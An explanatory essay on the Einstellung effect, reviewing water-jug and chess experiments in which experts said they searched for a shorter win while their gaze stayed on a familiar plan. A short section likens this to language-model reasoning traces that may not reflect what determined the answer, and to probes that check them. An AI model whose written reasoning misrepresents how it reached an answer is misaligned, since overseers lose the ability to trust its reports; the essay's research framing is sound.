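# Chess experts who report searching while their eyes stay on a familiar plan, and what this suggests about AI reasoning traces

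## Familiar solutions, better solutions and reports of thinking

The Einstellung effect occurs when the first, familiar solution that comes to mind prevents a person from finding a better one. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, first with arithmetic puzzles and later with chess. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the eye movements of expert chess players who faced a position with two wins, one familiar and one shorter. The players found the familiar win and said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares involved in the plan they already had.

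This gap between report and gaze comes from one small study. According to *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), an article for general readers, five players looked at that position. The finding is relevant outside chess partly because AI systems now produce something like a player's commentary. Many language models write out long reasoning before they answer, including passages where they write that they are checking or reconsidering something, and researchers have begun to test whether those passages match the computation behind the answer.

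### Luchins's water jugs

*Einstellung* is German for an attitude or a setting, and English-speaking psychologists often translate it as "mental set". *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Shulman's 1951 master's thesis at McGill University, reports that the psychologists Zener and Duncker trained people in Berlin in the late 1920s to solve a run of problems in one way, and saw them overlook an obvious and simpler solution to the next. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins followed up this unpublished work and made the effect famous in 1942.

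Luchins's version needs only subtraction. A person imagines three unmarked jugs and as much water as they like, and has to measure out an exact amount. In an example that Bilalić and McLeod work through, the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solver fills the largest jug, pours off enough to fill the 21-unit jug, and then fills the 3-unit jug twice from what remains:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

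If A, B and C stand for the three jugs in order, the method is B − A − 2C. Luchins gave his participants several problems in a row that all yielded to this formula, and they soon became quick at it. Then came a problem with jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The trained method still works:

49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20

But so does a single step:

23 − 3 = 20

Summarizing Luchins's experiment in *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report that over 80% of the participants missed the short method on problems of this kind. Luchins then gave the participants a problem that looked much the same but no longer fitted the formula. With jugs of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, B − A − 2C leaves 42 units, while 28 − 3 gives the answer. Sixty-four percent of the trained participants failed to solve this problem, compared with 5% of controls who had skipped the training.

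The training consisted only of successful practice, yet people who had done more problems of this type did far worse on an easy one than people who had done fewer.

The size of the effect depends on the amount of practice, and later evidence supports one part of Luchins's result better than the other. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 American undergraduates between zero and 40 training problems. With no training, 76% used the short method on both of the next two problems. After five training problems, 27% did, which fits Luchins's result well. Yet everyone in the five-problem group solved the final problem, which most of Luchins's participants had failed. A majority failed it only after 40 training problems, with 43% solving it. The practised groups averaged about a dozen students each, so the percentages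 are rough, but the downward trend was clear. These data count against Luchins's claim that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. The safer conclusion is that a little practice is enough to make people overlook a shortcut, but making them unable to solve an easy problem takes more practice or other conditions. Time pressure may be one such condition, since Luchins found, in Shulman's account, that people under pressure clung harder to the long method.

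### Why the design needs two kinds of problem

A two-solution problem, such as the one with the 23, 49 and 3 jugs, can be solved with either the familiar or the better solution. A one-solution problem is nearly the same, but altered so that only the better solution works. Neither type is much use without the other. Many papers call them "critical" and "extinction" problems, respectively.

If an experimenter uses only the two-solution problem, a participant's long answer doesn't show that the familiar solution blocked the shorter one. The long answer is correct, and choosing it may have been sensible. Shulman pointed out that a practised solver can run through B − A − 2C in a few seconds and would probably lose time by stopping to look for a shortcut. Or the participant may not have known the shorter method and would have missed it anyway.

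The one-solution problem tests whether a person missed the better solution because they lacked the knowledge to find it. The experimenter removes the familiar solution, leaves the better one in place, and asks the same person to try again. If they now find it, they already had the knowledge, and they probably missed it earlier because the familiar solution was present. If they fail again, the result is ambiguous, because the familiar method may still be getting in the way even though it no longer works, so Luchins needed controls. Only 5% of them failed the last problem, which showed that it was easy without the training and that ignorance could not explain the trained group's 64% failure rate. Accounts differ on what the controls did. *Inflexibility of Experts* reports that they began with the two-solution problems, whereas Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in a later review, *The Mechanism of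 the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, report that they saw only the final problem. In both accounts, the controls had no practice with the long method, as the comparison requires.

Ignorance was never a very plausible reason for missing the better solution to the jug problems, since anyone can take 3 from 23. In chess it is a serious possibility, because a player may be unable to find the winning sequence. In 1990, the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave six players problems that contained a familiar solution and a better one, and only 11% of the solutions they chose were the better ones. A matched group of six saw versions in which a change to one piece had disabled the familiar solution, and they found the better one 69% of the time. This suggests that players of that standard could usually find it. But the players who missed it never tried the altered versions, so the result does not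 establish that they could have found it.

Bilalić and colleagues raised this objection and designed chess problems to address it. In their main position, White can force checkmate in five moves with a "smothered mate", a pattern that young players learn early. White sacrifices the queen on a square beside the black king, where a rook has to capture it. The king's own pieces then block its escape, and a knight delivers mate from f7. White can also force mate in three moves with a less familiar sequence, which starts with the same queen check but differs from the second move. To make the one-solution problem, the experimenters moved a black bishop from c6 to h5, where it guards f7, so the smothered mate fails but the mate in three still works. Every expert who had missed the shorter mate in the original position found it in the altered one.

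So these players knew the solution. They might still have been content with the forced win they had found, as Shulman's jug solvers may have been with their answers, and a player could reasonably stop there. Saariluoma had made this more likely in his first chess problems by asking players to find a checkmate as fast as possible. Bilalić and colleagues asked for the shortest way to win and set no time limit. They also asked the players to talk while they worked, and the players said they had kept looking. The argument relies on these reports because an experimenter who sees only the final answer cannot easily tell a player who searched and found nothing from one who never searched. Eye tracking provided a second source of evidence about whether the players had kept looking.

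### Ratings, eye movements and verbal reports

Chess suits this research because Elo ratings measure players' strength. A player's rating rises when they do better than expected against rated opponents and falls when they do worse. Bilalić and colleagues describe a scale with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, and they sort players into the following bands.

| Name used in the studies | Rating | Standard deviations above the mean (approximate) |
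|---|---|---|
| Class C | 1400–1600 | 0 |
| Class B | 1600–1800 | 1 |
| Class A | 1800–2000 | 2 |
| Candidate Master | 2000–2200 | 3 |
| Master | 2200–2400 | 4 |
| International Master | 2400–2500 | 5 |
| Grand Master | above 2500 | 5.5 |

The researchers chose the label "Candidate Master" for players rated 2000–2200 instead of the usual "Expert", because all the stronger players are experts too. The standard Elo formula converts a rating gap into an expected result. A player rated d points below their opponent has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A gap of 200 points gives about 0.24, and a gap of 600 points, or three standard deviations, gives about 0.03. Researchers can therefore express the effect of a familiar solution as a loss of playing strength, by finding how weak a player must be to do as badly on the one-solution problem as an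 expert does on the two-solution problem.

When a person looks at a chessboard, their eyes rest briefly on one place, then jump to another. Each rest is a fixation. (Psychologists also speak of "fixation" on an idea, but here the word refers only to the eyes.) A dwell, as Sheridan and Reingold (2013) use the term in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, is one or more consecutive fixations in a region before the eyes leave it. Looking time is the share of a period that the eyes spend on chosen squares or a chosen region. Players with the same looking time can differ in the number and length of their dwells. If two players each spend 20 seconds out of 50 on one corner of the board, both have a looking time of 40%, but one may have made two long dwells and the other ten short ones.

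Sheridan and Reingold sampled eye position 1,000 times a second, with an error of less than half a degree of visual angle, on a board whose squares were about 3.4 degrees wide. There is therefore little doubt about which square a player was looking at. It is harder to tell what the player was thinking about, because a strong player can follow moves in their head without looking at the squares involved.

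Verbal reports differ mainly in when people give them. A think-aloud report is what a person says about their thinking while solving a problem. *Inflexibility of Experts* relies on these reports, which the experimenters tape-recorded. A retrospective report is given afterward. Sheridan and Reingold interviewed players at the end of the session, showing them pictures of the problems with a dotted line around one region of the board and asking what they had been thinking about it. A retrospective report leaves the player free to concentrate during the task, but it depends on memory, and a question about one marked region may itself suggest an answer. A think-aloud report relies much less on memory, but it still captures only what the player notices and can put into words.

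### Reasoning traces and the question they share with chess

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, computing each piece from all the text before it. Many models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Often the trace reaches a candidate answer partway through and then goes back over it. This later part is called the reflection. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the model's answer. A trace can be sensible, fluent and correct but still unfaithful if the answer came from something the trace leaves out.

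Researchers can examine a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces each piece of text. They can use a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from those activations, such as the answer the model is about to give. In a comparison with the chess study, the trace corresponds to the player's report and the probe to the eye tracker. The comparison is imperfect because a player's remarks accompany the search for a move, whereas each piece of a trace becomes input to the computation of the next, so a trace may be part of the work as well as a description of it.

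In both settings, when a report of deliberation disagrees with a measurement of processing, it is hard to know what to conclude about either. A player who says "I am looking for something shorter" while their eyes stay on the old plan may be mistaken about what they are doing. They may also be trying to search but keep returning to the same squares, in which case the report is accurate about the effort but misleading about the range of the search. Similarly, if a probe can read a model's final answer before its reflection begins, the reflection may have no effect on the answer, or it may be a check that would have changed the answer if there had been an error to find.

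## What chess players said while looking for a shorter win

Psychologists have used the spoken thoughts of chess players as data since the late 1930s. In *Thought and choice in chess*, de Groot (1978) recounts that he began this work as a psychology student in Amsterdam. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to choose a move while saying as fully as they could what they were planning and calculating. His players included two world champions. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet used the same method with a position in which a familiar win could keep players from noticing a shorter one. They adapted the position from Saariluoma's 1990 experiments.

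In one of those experiments, which Bilalić and colleagues describe in detail, Saariluoma adapted Luchins's water-jug design to chess. Twelve players solved four problems by smothered mate, then saw a position where smothered mate still worked but there were also two shorter wins. Ten of them missed both. Saariluoma then had half the players practise one of the shorter wins and half the other, and showed everyone the position again. Each group found the shorter win it had practised and overlooked the other. The exceptions were a master, who had found a shorter win the first time, and a Grand Master, who saw both.

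The Independent's *Chess*, a newspaper column, describes what players do when pressed to look again at another of Saariluoma's positions. In this one, the smothered mate takes five moves and the quickest win takes four. Players usually announce mate in five, look a little longer when the experimenter asks for something faster, and say there is nothing. Even strong players may deny that a faster mate exists after being told that it does. If asked why, they mention two other first moves, a queen check on c4 and a queen capture on h7, and explain why neither works. But the faster mate starts with the same two moves as the one they found. On the third move, the knight captures on d8 instead of going to h6. On this account the players did search, but they looked for a different first move when they needed a different third one. The column gives no numbers, so this evidence is only anecdotal.

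### The position and its two wins

Chess notation names each square by its column, lettered a to h from White's left, and its row, numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight. A plus sign marks a check, two plus signs mark a check from two pieces at once, and # marks checkmate.

In the main position used by Bilalić and colleagues, White moves first and has a queen on e2, a knight on g5 and a bishop on b2. Black's king is on g8, with pawns in front of it on g7 and h7. The smothered mate runs as follows.

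| Move | White | Black | Why Black has no better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qe6+ | Kh8 | The queen attacks the king along a diagonal. If the king goes to f8 instead, the knight mates on h7. |
| 2 | Nf7+ | Kg8 | The knight attacks the king in the corner, and g8 is the only free square. |
| 3 | Nh6++ | Kh8 | The knight attacks the king from h6 and, by leaving f7, reopens the queen's diagonal. Black cannot answer two checks with one capture, so the king has to move. |
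| 4 | Qg8+ | Rxg8 | The knight guards the queen, so the king cannot take it and the rook must. |
| 5 | Nf7# | | The king's own rook and pawns occupy every square it could escape to. |

The mate in three begins with the same check, 1. Qe6+ Kh8. White then plays 2. Qh6, which gives no check but places the queen directly in front of Black's pawns. The pawn on g7 cannot take the queen, though it first appears able to, because capturing would expose Black's king to the bishop on b2. White now threatens mate on h7, where the knight supports the queen, and on g7, where the bishop does. Black cannot stop both threats. If a rook moves to d7 to protect g7, the queen mates on h7, and if the king moves to g8, the queen mates on g7.

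The shorter win may be harder to see because both wins start with the same move. Bilalić and colleagues point out that a player has to recognize the pattern in an imagined position, one move ahead of the position on the screen.

In the one-solution problem, the black bishop stands on h5 instead of c6, so it can take the knight as soon as the knight reaches f7 on the second move. Against the mate in three, the bishop adds only one defence, retreating to g6 to guard h7, but then the queen mates on g7.

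### Who found the mate in three

Bilalić and colleagues tested 34 experts recruited from chess clubs in Oxford, Tuzla and Sarajevo and at the 2003 Bosnian team championship. Each sat alone with the experimenter and saw the two-solution problem on a laptop. Those who missed the shorter solution, a mate in three, then saw the one-solution problem. Another 24 players, from Classes A, B and C, saw only the one-solution problem, so the researchers could judge how hard the mate in three was without a competing plan.

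| Players | Number | Found the mate in three, two-solution problem | Found it, one-solution problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 6 | 100% | not shown |
| International Masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | not shown | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | not shown | 13% |
| Class C | 8 | not shown | 0% |

The 23 experts who missed the shorter mate all found it once the bishop had moved. According to the think-aloud reports, every expert noticed the familiar plan, the smothered mate, first. This included the Grand Masters, who then went on to find the shorter mate.

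The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a model that relates a player's rating to the odds of finding the shorter mate. For every 100 points of rating lost, the odds fell by a factor of 3.67. The model gives a 64% chance to a player rated 2550, 32% at 2450, 12% at 2350 and 1% at 2150. All six Grand Masters found the shorter mate, but if their true rate were 64%, this would still happen about 7% of the time (0.64⁶ ≈ 0.07), so six players are too few to show that Grand Masters are immune to the distraction of the smothered mate. The trend across the ratings is much better supported. It also doesn't reverse among weaker players, who might have been less distracted by the smothered mate because they knew it less well. The researchers tried the two-solution problem on several players below Candidate Master, and all of them missed the shorter win.

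Twelve other experts, with an average rating of 2231, looked at both solutions and guessed how many players at each level would find the shorter one. They predicted 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters. The actual figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. "You will have to find a harder problem than this," one told the experimenters. Some of the error may be hindsight, since these judges had already seen the answer. But they also knew the smothered mate was there, and they evidently badly underestimated how much a familiar plan can keep other strong players from noticing.

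### A loss of three standard deviations

The researchers expressed the effect as lost playing strength by matching each group of experts on the two-solution problem with the weaker group that did about as well on the one-solution problem. International Masters (50%) matched most closely with Class A players (63%), Masters (18%) with Class B players (13%), and Candidate Masters (0%) with Class C players (0%). The average ratings in these pairs differ by 548, 628 and 623 points, so the presence of the smothered mate lowered the experts' performance by roughly three standard deviations.

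The first experiment supports this estimate only loosely. Each weaker group had eight players, so 63% is five people and 13% is one. The match at 0% is even weaker evidence, because players much weaker than Class C would also have scored zero, so the true loss for Candidate Masters could be larger than three standard deviations.

A second experiment supports the figure with more data. Bilalić and colleagues gave five problems to 36 new experts, 12 at each of three levels, and gave the one-solution versions to the same 24 weaker players as before. On the four harder problems, International and Grand Masters found the better move in 92% of cases, against 91% for Class A players who had no familiar alternative in front of them. Masters scored 69% and Class B players 66%. Candidate Masters scored 35%, below the 47% of Class C players. The paired groups again differ by a little over 600 rating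 points, and each percentage is now based on 32 to 48 attempts. The loss applies to finding one particular move while another good one is in view, not to general playing strength.

### How long the players kept looking

Every player in the first experiment kept looking after finding the smothered mate, and said so. Grand Masters took a median of 7 seconds to find the shorter mate, while the International Masters and Masters who found it took medians of 9 and 10 seconds. Those who failed searched for a median of 9 seconds (International Masters) or 8 seconds (Masters and Candidate Masters) before declaring that the smothered mate was the answer.

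The successful players did not spend more time searching, which Bilalić and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that better players succeed because they care more or try longer. They propose instead that a player first retrieves a plan from memory and then searches briefly for a better one, and that stronger players get more out of the same few seconds because they know more.

The times show that success did not require a longer search, but they are weaker evidence that everyone was equally persistent. The Grand Masters' median of 7 seconds is how long they took to find the shorter win, while the Candidate Masters' median of 8 seconds is how long they looked before deciding to stop. Nobody knows how long the Grand Masters would have continued if they had found nothing.

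Eight seconds also seems to have been too short for the weaker experts. On the one-solution problem, Candidate Masters needed an average of 120 seconds to find the same mate, Masters 44 and International Masters 23. The smothered mate they had just seen may account for some of that time. But in their later review, Bilalić and colleagues report that a comparable group of experts who had not seen the earlier position still took 37 seconds. A Candidate Master who gave the original position two minutes might have found the mate in three, or might have kept returning to the smothered mate. The experiment does not show which, because the players were free to stop searching and did so.

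The players kept searching after they had found a solution that won the game, so this doesn't make them careless. As the researchers note, they had trouble because nothing on the board showed that their answer was wrong. The familiar plan may therefore have both interfered with their search and made it feel reasonable to stop.

### Other positions

A result that held only for the smothered mate, one of the most memorable patterns in chess, would be of limited interest, so the second experiment used a wider range of positions, three of them Saariluoma's. The better solution now differed from the familiar one from the first move, and players had five minutes to find the best move. In one position, a familiar knight check wins a rook for a knight, while a less obvious queen sacrifice forces mate in three.

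Every expert who missed a better move in this experiment found it in the altered version. The think-aloud reports again showed that all the players who chose the familiar move had first looked for a better one. Of the five minutes they had, Candidate Masters who failed to find it searched for a median of 22 seconds, and those who succeeded for 20.

Two of the problems help show when the effect occurs. On the easiest, every expert found the better move despite the familiar one, but fewer than half of the Class C players did. A familiar plan therefore seems to block a better one mainly when the better one is hard for that particular player. On another problem, the familiar move led to a forced loss. The experts did worst on this one, and even among International Masters and Grandmasters a quarter missed the right move. Settling for a familiar win is defensible because it still wins, but that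 defence doesn't apply to the players who missed the right move here, and they had also looked for an alternative.

In the smothered-mate position, every player saw the familiar plan first, but in the second experiment some players saw the better move at once. International and Grand Masters did so in 50% of cases, Masters in 25% and Candidate Masters in 9%. This partly explains why stronger players did better, but they also did better when they didn't see the better move immediately. In the three problems where some players saw it at once, International and Grand Masters who hadn't done so later found it 11 times out of 12, compared with 13 out of 24 for Masters and 11 out of 32 for Candidate Masters.

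In the third experiment, familiar knowledge was instead a reason to reject a plan. Twelve specialists in one opening, playing Black, saw three related positions. In the first, the standard plan of advancing a pawn to g5 works. In the second, a white bishop stands on e2 instead of d3, and the plan fails. All twelve knew this and answered both correctly. In the third, the bishop is still on e2, but a white knight has moved from d4 to b3, where it can no longer reach the square it needs, so the plan works again. Four of the five Grand Masters found it, but the other Grand Master and all seven weaker players did not.

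Most of the players mentioned the right plan while thinking aloud, then dismissed it as bad. The successful Grand Masters disliked it too at first, but they also disliked the alternatives, went back to it and calculated further. The players who rejected the plan failed at a different point from those in the first experiment. Their spoken reports show that they had thought of it but misjudged it.

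### Why the familiar plan comes first

Bilalić and colleagues compare three theories of how practice shapes memory. All three predict that a familiar plan will come to mind quickly and without effort.

The first, from research on expertise, holds that players store common groups of pieces as single units, called chunks, some of which grow into templates, larger patterns with slots for details that vary from game to game. These patterns are linked to moves and plans. Because the smothered mate arises in many settings, more patterns are linked to it than to the mate in three, and a glance at the board is likely to activate at least one of them.

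ACT-R, a general model of cognition by the psychologist John Anderson, relies more on past success. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) describes the production rule as the central concept of the model's predecessor, ACT*. A production rule links a condition to an action, such as "if the king is in the corner behind its own pawns, try the knight check". Each rule grows stronger with practice, and the strongest rule that fits the situation tends to be applied. Anderson (1996) adds that activation selects knowledge according to the statistics of the environment, so what has often been useful in a setting becomes easier to retrieve there. On this account, players think of the smothered mate first because it has worked so often.

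The third is instance theory. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposes that memory keeps a separate trace of every encounter with a problem, and that merely attending to a problem retrieves the traces connected with it, whether or not the person wants them. The traces race one another, and they also race any general method the person could use to work out an answer. The first to finish supplies the response. As traces accumulate, the fastest of them tends to get faster, which fits the usual course of practice:

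RT = a + bN^(−c)

RT is the time a task takes after N practice trials, a is the fastest time a person can reach, b is the amount they can improve, and c is the rate at which they learn. The gains are large at first and shrink later.

A simple version of the race shows why frequency matters. Suppose a player has n traces of the familiar plan and m traces of the better one, all with the same average time and spread of times. The familiar plan then comes first with probability n / (n + m). If there are 90 traces of the familiar plan and 10 of the better one, the familiar plan comes first nine times out of ten.

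The theories differ in how well they explain the players who saw the better move at once. In a simple race between memory traces, a Grand Master who sees the better move first in half of cases should have about as many traces of it as of the familiar move. Bilalić and colleagues consider this hard to reconcile with instance theory, and see a similar difficulty for ACT-R, in which the rule with more past successes should win. They prefer templates because, with many finely differentiated patterns in memory, a small detail of the position could bring a rare plan to mind.

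The evidence for that preference is thin. Gobet helped develop template theory, and the experiments were not designed to decide among the three theories. More importantly, the researchers called a solution "familiar" if an average player was likely to spot it, and did not measure how often Grand Masters had met each pattern. A plan that is rare for a club player may be routine for someone who has studied chess full time for years. If so, all three theories can explain why it came first. Instance theory also has problems outside chess. Rickard, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, had people practise invented arithmetic problems until they could recall the answers. He found that the formula above described calculation and recall separately but not the whole course of practice. This counts against Logan's general account of learning, but does not bear directly on chess.

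All three theories explain the first few moments better than what follows. A player who has retrieved the smothered mate could, in principle, set it aside and look for a shorter win. In *Chess and content-oriented psychology of thinking*, Saariluoma (2001) suggests a reason this is difficult. He argues that players think with "thought models", such as smothered mate, that combine a recognizable arrangement of pieces with a set of moves. Once a player recognizes a model, it sets the goal of the search, and the player considers mainly moves that serve that goal or could defeat it. A queen move to h6 has no role in a smothered mate, so a player still using that model would have little reason to think of it, even if they sincerely wanted a shorter win.

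### What a think-aloud report can establish

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) presents the best-known theory of such reports, and Bilalić and colleagues followed the procedure that these two psychologists later set out. According to the theory, people who think aloud put into words what they are attending to at that moment, which is what is in short-term memory. This often includes goals and intermediate results, such as the digit carried in a multiplication. Thinking aloud should slow people down slightly without changing how they solve the problem, although later tests have found that it also changes accuracy on some tasks.

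Ericsson and Simon also rank reports by how easily a person could have produced them without recalling their own thinking. If someone is asked whether they pursued a certain subgoal, a "yes" is weak evidence because anyone could say it. Naming the subgoal unprompted is much better evidence, especially if it suits the problem and fits what else the person did.

By this standard, the chess players' statement that they were looking for a shorter win is fairly good evidence that they had that goal. They said it during the task and acted accordingly, working for several more seconds after finding a forced mate. The evidence would be stronger if the goal had been their own idea. The experimenter had just told them to find the shortest win, and a player might repeat an instruction without doing much to follow it.

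The players' reports are less informative about how they pursued the goal. In Ericsson and Simon's account, recognition can take as little as a twentieth of a second and leaves only its result in short-term memory, so a player can report seeing the smothered mate but not how they came to see it. Highly practised steps also leave nothing to report. De Groot had observed that grandmasters often don't mention a move when they recognize it directly, so a move's absence from a report doesn't prove that the player never considered it. The principles that guide the choice of moves are even harder to report. Saariluoma argues that a small set of rules explains which moves players consider, and he notes that players use these rules constantly but never mention them.

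The specialists' reports in the third experiment were informative because the players named the ideas they were weighing. For the smothered-mate position, Bilalić and colleagues report how long the players searched but not which moves they mentioned while searching. The players might have been trying new queen moves, or replaying the smothered mate in the hope of saving a move. Bilalić and McLeod later wrote that the players' reports gave no insight into why they could not find the faster win.

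Asking the players where on the board they were searching probably would not have helped much. Ericsson and Simon cite gaze direction as an example of something people do not ordinarily attend to, so they would have to start monitoring it in order to report it.

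## Where the players looked while they said they were searching

In 2007, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet therefore gave the smothered-mate position to a new group of players and recorded their gaze with an infrared camera instead of asking them where they looked. They published the experiment in 2008 and described it again, with graphs, in their 2010 review.

### Two groups of Candidate Masters

All the new players were Candidate Masters. In the think-aloud experiment, nobody at this level had found the mate in three while the smothered mate was available, so these players were likely to miss it too. According to Bilalić and McLeod, five saw the two-solution problem and a separate group saw only the one-solution problem. As before, the players had to find the quickest forced win.

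The separate comparison group mattered for the gaze data because the five players had the smothered mate fresh in mind by the time they saw the altered position. That group showed how Candidate Masters look at almost the same board when no familiar plan works.

None of the five Candidate Masters found the mate in three, and everyone in the comparison group did. If 40% of Candidate Masters could find it, five in a row would still miss it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). But the 11 in the earlier think-aloud experiment also missed it, and 16 in a row would do so only about three times in 10,000 (0.6¹⁶ ≈ 0.0003), so the failure is well supported. The think-aloud experiment had no eye tracker, so the evidence about gaze comes from the five alone.

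All five players said they had looked for a shorter win after spotting the smothered mate, but it is less clear when they said so. Bilalić and colleagues write in their review that the players "said that they looked", which could describe a remark made during the task or after it. Bilalić and McLeod write that the players said they were looking, which suggests a remark made during the task. An experimenter can compare a remark with the gaze of the same few seconds only if the player made it during the task. Neither account quotes what the players said about their search or matches it to a point in the recording, so the comparison is between a general statement that they looked for a shorter win and the gaze record as a whole.

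### The squares that counted

The researchers used gaze to measure the players' interest in each plan, choosing squares that they considered crucial to one solution but not the other. They chose three squares for the smothered mate (f7, g8 and g5) and four for the mate in three (b2, h6, h7 and g7). They left out squares that clearly belong to both, such as e6, where the queen gives the first check.

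The moves themselves show that the division is not clean.

| Square | Counted for | Role in the smothered mate | Role in the mate in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| f7 | Familiar solution | The knight checks there and later mates there | None |
| g8 | Familiar solution | White sacrifices the queen there | The king starts there and may return there on move 2 |
| g5 | Familiar solution | The knight starts there | The knight supports the queen's mate on h7 from there |
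| b2 | Optimal solution | None | The bishop stops the g7 pawn from taking the queen and supports mate on g7 |
| h6 | Optimal solution | The knight gives double check from there | The queen moves there on move 2 |
| h7 | Optimal solution | Black's own pawn blocks the king's escape | The queen can mate there |
| g7 | Optimal solution | Black's own pawn blocks the king's escape | The queen can mate there |

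Only f7 and b2 belong to a single plan. The most striking case is h6, because the knight must land there for the smothered mate to work. Bilalić and colleagues do not explain the choice in their review. A likely reason is that the queen's move to h6 is the one move a player must think of to find the shorter win.

Counting h6 this way biases the measure against the researchers' conclusion. Suppose a player replays the smothered mate and looks at f7 for two seconds, g8 for two seconds and h6 for one. The player spent all five seconds on the familiar plan, but the measure counts one of them toward the mate in three. It therefore understates how much the players looked at the familiar plan and overstates how much they looked at the better one. The pawns on g7 and h7 create the same bias.

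The squares g5 and g8 bias the result the other way. Anyone looking for a checkmate has to look at the king on g8, and a player wondering how to attack h7 would look at the knight on g5. The measure counts both as interest in the smothered mate. The coding of h6 makes the result more cautious, but the net bias of the whole measure could run in either direction.

The one-solution group gives a better baseline than chance, because those players saw the same king, knight and pawns in the same places. If players spread their gaze evenly over all 64 squares, the three familiar squares would receive 3/64 of it, or 4.7%, and the four optimal squares, which belong to the mate in three, would receive 4/64, or 6.3%. These figures are only a rough baseline, because players concentrate on the pieces and the area around the king, and six of the seven squares lie close to the black king.

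### What the recordings showed

The five players kept looking at the squares of the smothered mate throughout the attempt and spent little time on the squares of the mate in three. Players in the one-solution group at first spent about equal time on the two sets of squares, then began to concentrate on those of the mate in three shortly before they announced it.

The equal start makes the result from the five players more convincing. If the king and the knight simply attracted everyone's eyes, the one-solution group should have favoured g8 and g5 as well. The three familiar squares received the same total looking time as the four optimal ones, so each familiar square received about a third more than each optimal one. The pieces may therefore have drawn some extra attention, but not enough to produce a large gap between the two sets of squares.

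Bilalić and colleagues plot looking time on a scale that ends at 50%, so on average the players never spent more than half their time on the three familiar squares. That share was still far above the 4.7% expected if they had looked at every square equally. The four optimal squares received little, so much of the remaining time must have gone to squares in neither set. Some of those squares, such as e6 and h8, belong to both plans. Others might belong to ideas the researchers did not code, such as a different first move for the queen. The players clearly favoured the familiar plan over the mate in three, but the measure cannot show how much they explored other ideas that didn't work.

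Each point on the graph for the two-solution problem is also an average of only five players' percentages. If one player's time on the familiar squares rose by 50 percentage points from one period to the next, the average would rise by 10 points even if the other four players' percentages didn't change.

### How much of the recording was search

The researchers treated the first 10 seconds and the last 5 seconds before the answer as separate periods, and divided the time between them into four equal quarters. Each quarter would last 5 seconds in a 35-second attempt and 20 seconds in a 95-second attempt. This lets them average attempts of different lengths. But the divisions are based only on elapsed time, so they do not mark when a player found the smothered mate or started looking for something else.

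In the think-aloud experiment, Candidate Masters spent a median of only 8 seconds looking for a shorter win. If the eye-tracked players did the same in a 35-second attempt, their search would start 3 seconds before the end of the fourth quarter and continue through the last 5 seconds. Until then they would have been working through the smothered mate, so we would expect their eyes to be on it.

The last 5 seconds are also hard to interpret, because a player who is about to announce the smothered mate may well run through it once more. The one-solution group likewise looked at the squares of the mate in three just before announcing it.

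There is still a reasonable case for the researchers' reading. The players noticed the smothered mate quickly, and in the think-aloud experiment it was the first thing every expert noticed. If the eye-tracked players had worked it out within 10 seconds, all four quarters would fall within the search, and their gaze in those quarters would be the best evidence of the gap between what they said and where they looked. A stronger test would measure gaze from the moment each player first mentioned the smothered mate.

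### The two meanings of 37 seconds

Published accounts conflict on how long the five players took. Bilalić and McLeod write that the players declared the smothered mate the fastest win after an average of 37 seconds. In the review, 37 seconds is instead how long experts who saw only the one-solution problem took to find the mate in three, compared with 78 seconds for experts who had met the two-solution problem first.

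The review is probably right. It gives the two times together, notes that one is about half the other, and refers readers to the 2008 paper. The 78 seconds also seems to come from the think-aloud experiment. Combining the average times that Bilalić and colleagues reported there for three International Masters, nine Masters and 11 Candidate Masters gives:

(3 × 23 + 9 × 44 + 11 × 120) / 23 ≈ 77.6

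Bilalić and McLeod give the 37-second figure on its own, in an article for general readers, and may have attached it to the wrong group. The two groups could also have taken the same average time by coincidence. But it is safer to treat 37 seconds as the time needed to solve the altered problem, and not as evidence of how long the five players searched. A later online version of the article, Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, repeats the figure.

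Bilalić and colleagues argue from the difference between 37 and 78 seconds that the familiar plan keeps distracting players after it has stopped working. They reason that players who had already studied nearly the same position should otherwise have been faster. If the 37-second group were Candidate Masters, like the eye-tracked players, the fairer comparison would be with the 120 seconds that Candidate Masters took, and the slowdown would be about threefold. Distraction is a plausible cause, but another is that the slower players had just searched an almost identical board, concluded that it held nothing shorter than the smothered mate, and saw little reason to search again.

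### "It is a different problem"

After the five players had solved the altered position, the researchers told them that the same mate had been possible on the earlier board. They were shocked. One called it impossible and insisted, "It is a different problem; it must be." This player was sure that they would have noticed such a simple solution. (The problem was indeed different, but only by the position of one bishop.)

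The reaction suggests that the players believed they had looked properly. Someone who had settled for the smothered mate because it was good enough would have little reason to insist that the first board had no shorter mate.

Their disbelief is weaker evidence that they had, because hindsight may explain it. Hindsight may also explain the overconfident guesses of the 12 experts in the think-aloud study, who had no failed search of their own to defend.

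### A loop between recognition and attention

Bilalić and colleagues explain the gaze pattern as a loop that begins with recognition. A player sees a familiar arrangement, here a king behind its own pawns with an enemy knight close by. This activates a schema, which is stored knowledge of how to handle such a situation. The schema directs attention toward the features relevant to it and away from the others. The player then notices mostly information that fits the plan, which strengthens the belief that the plan is right. Alternatives become less likely to come to mind, and attention returns to the same features, while the player still believes they are considering the position with an open mind.

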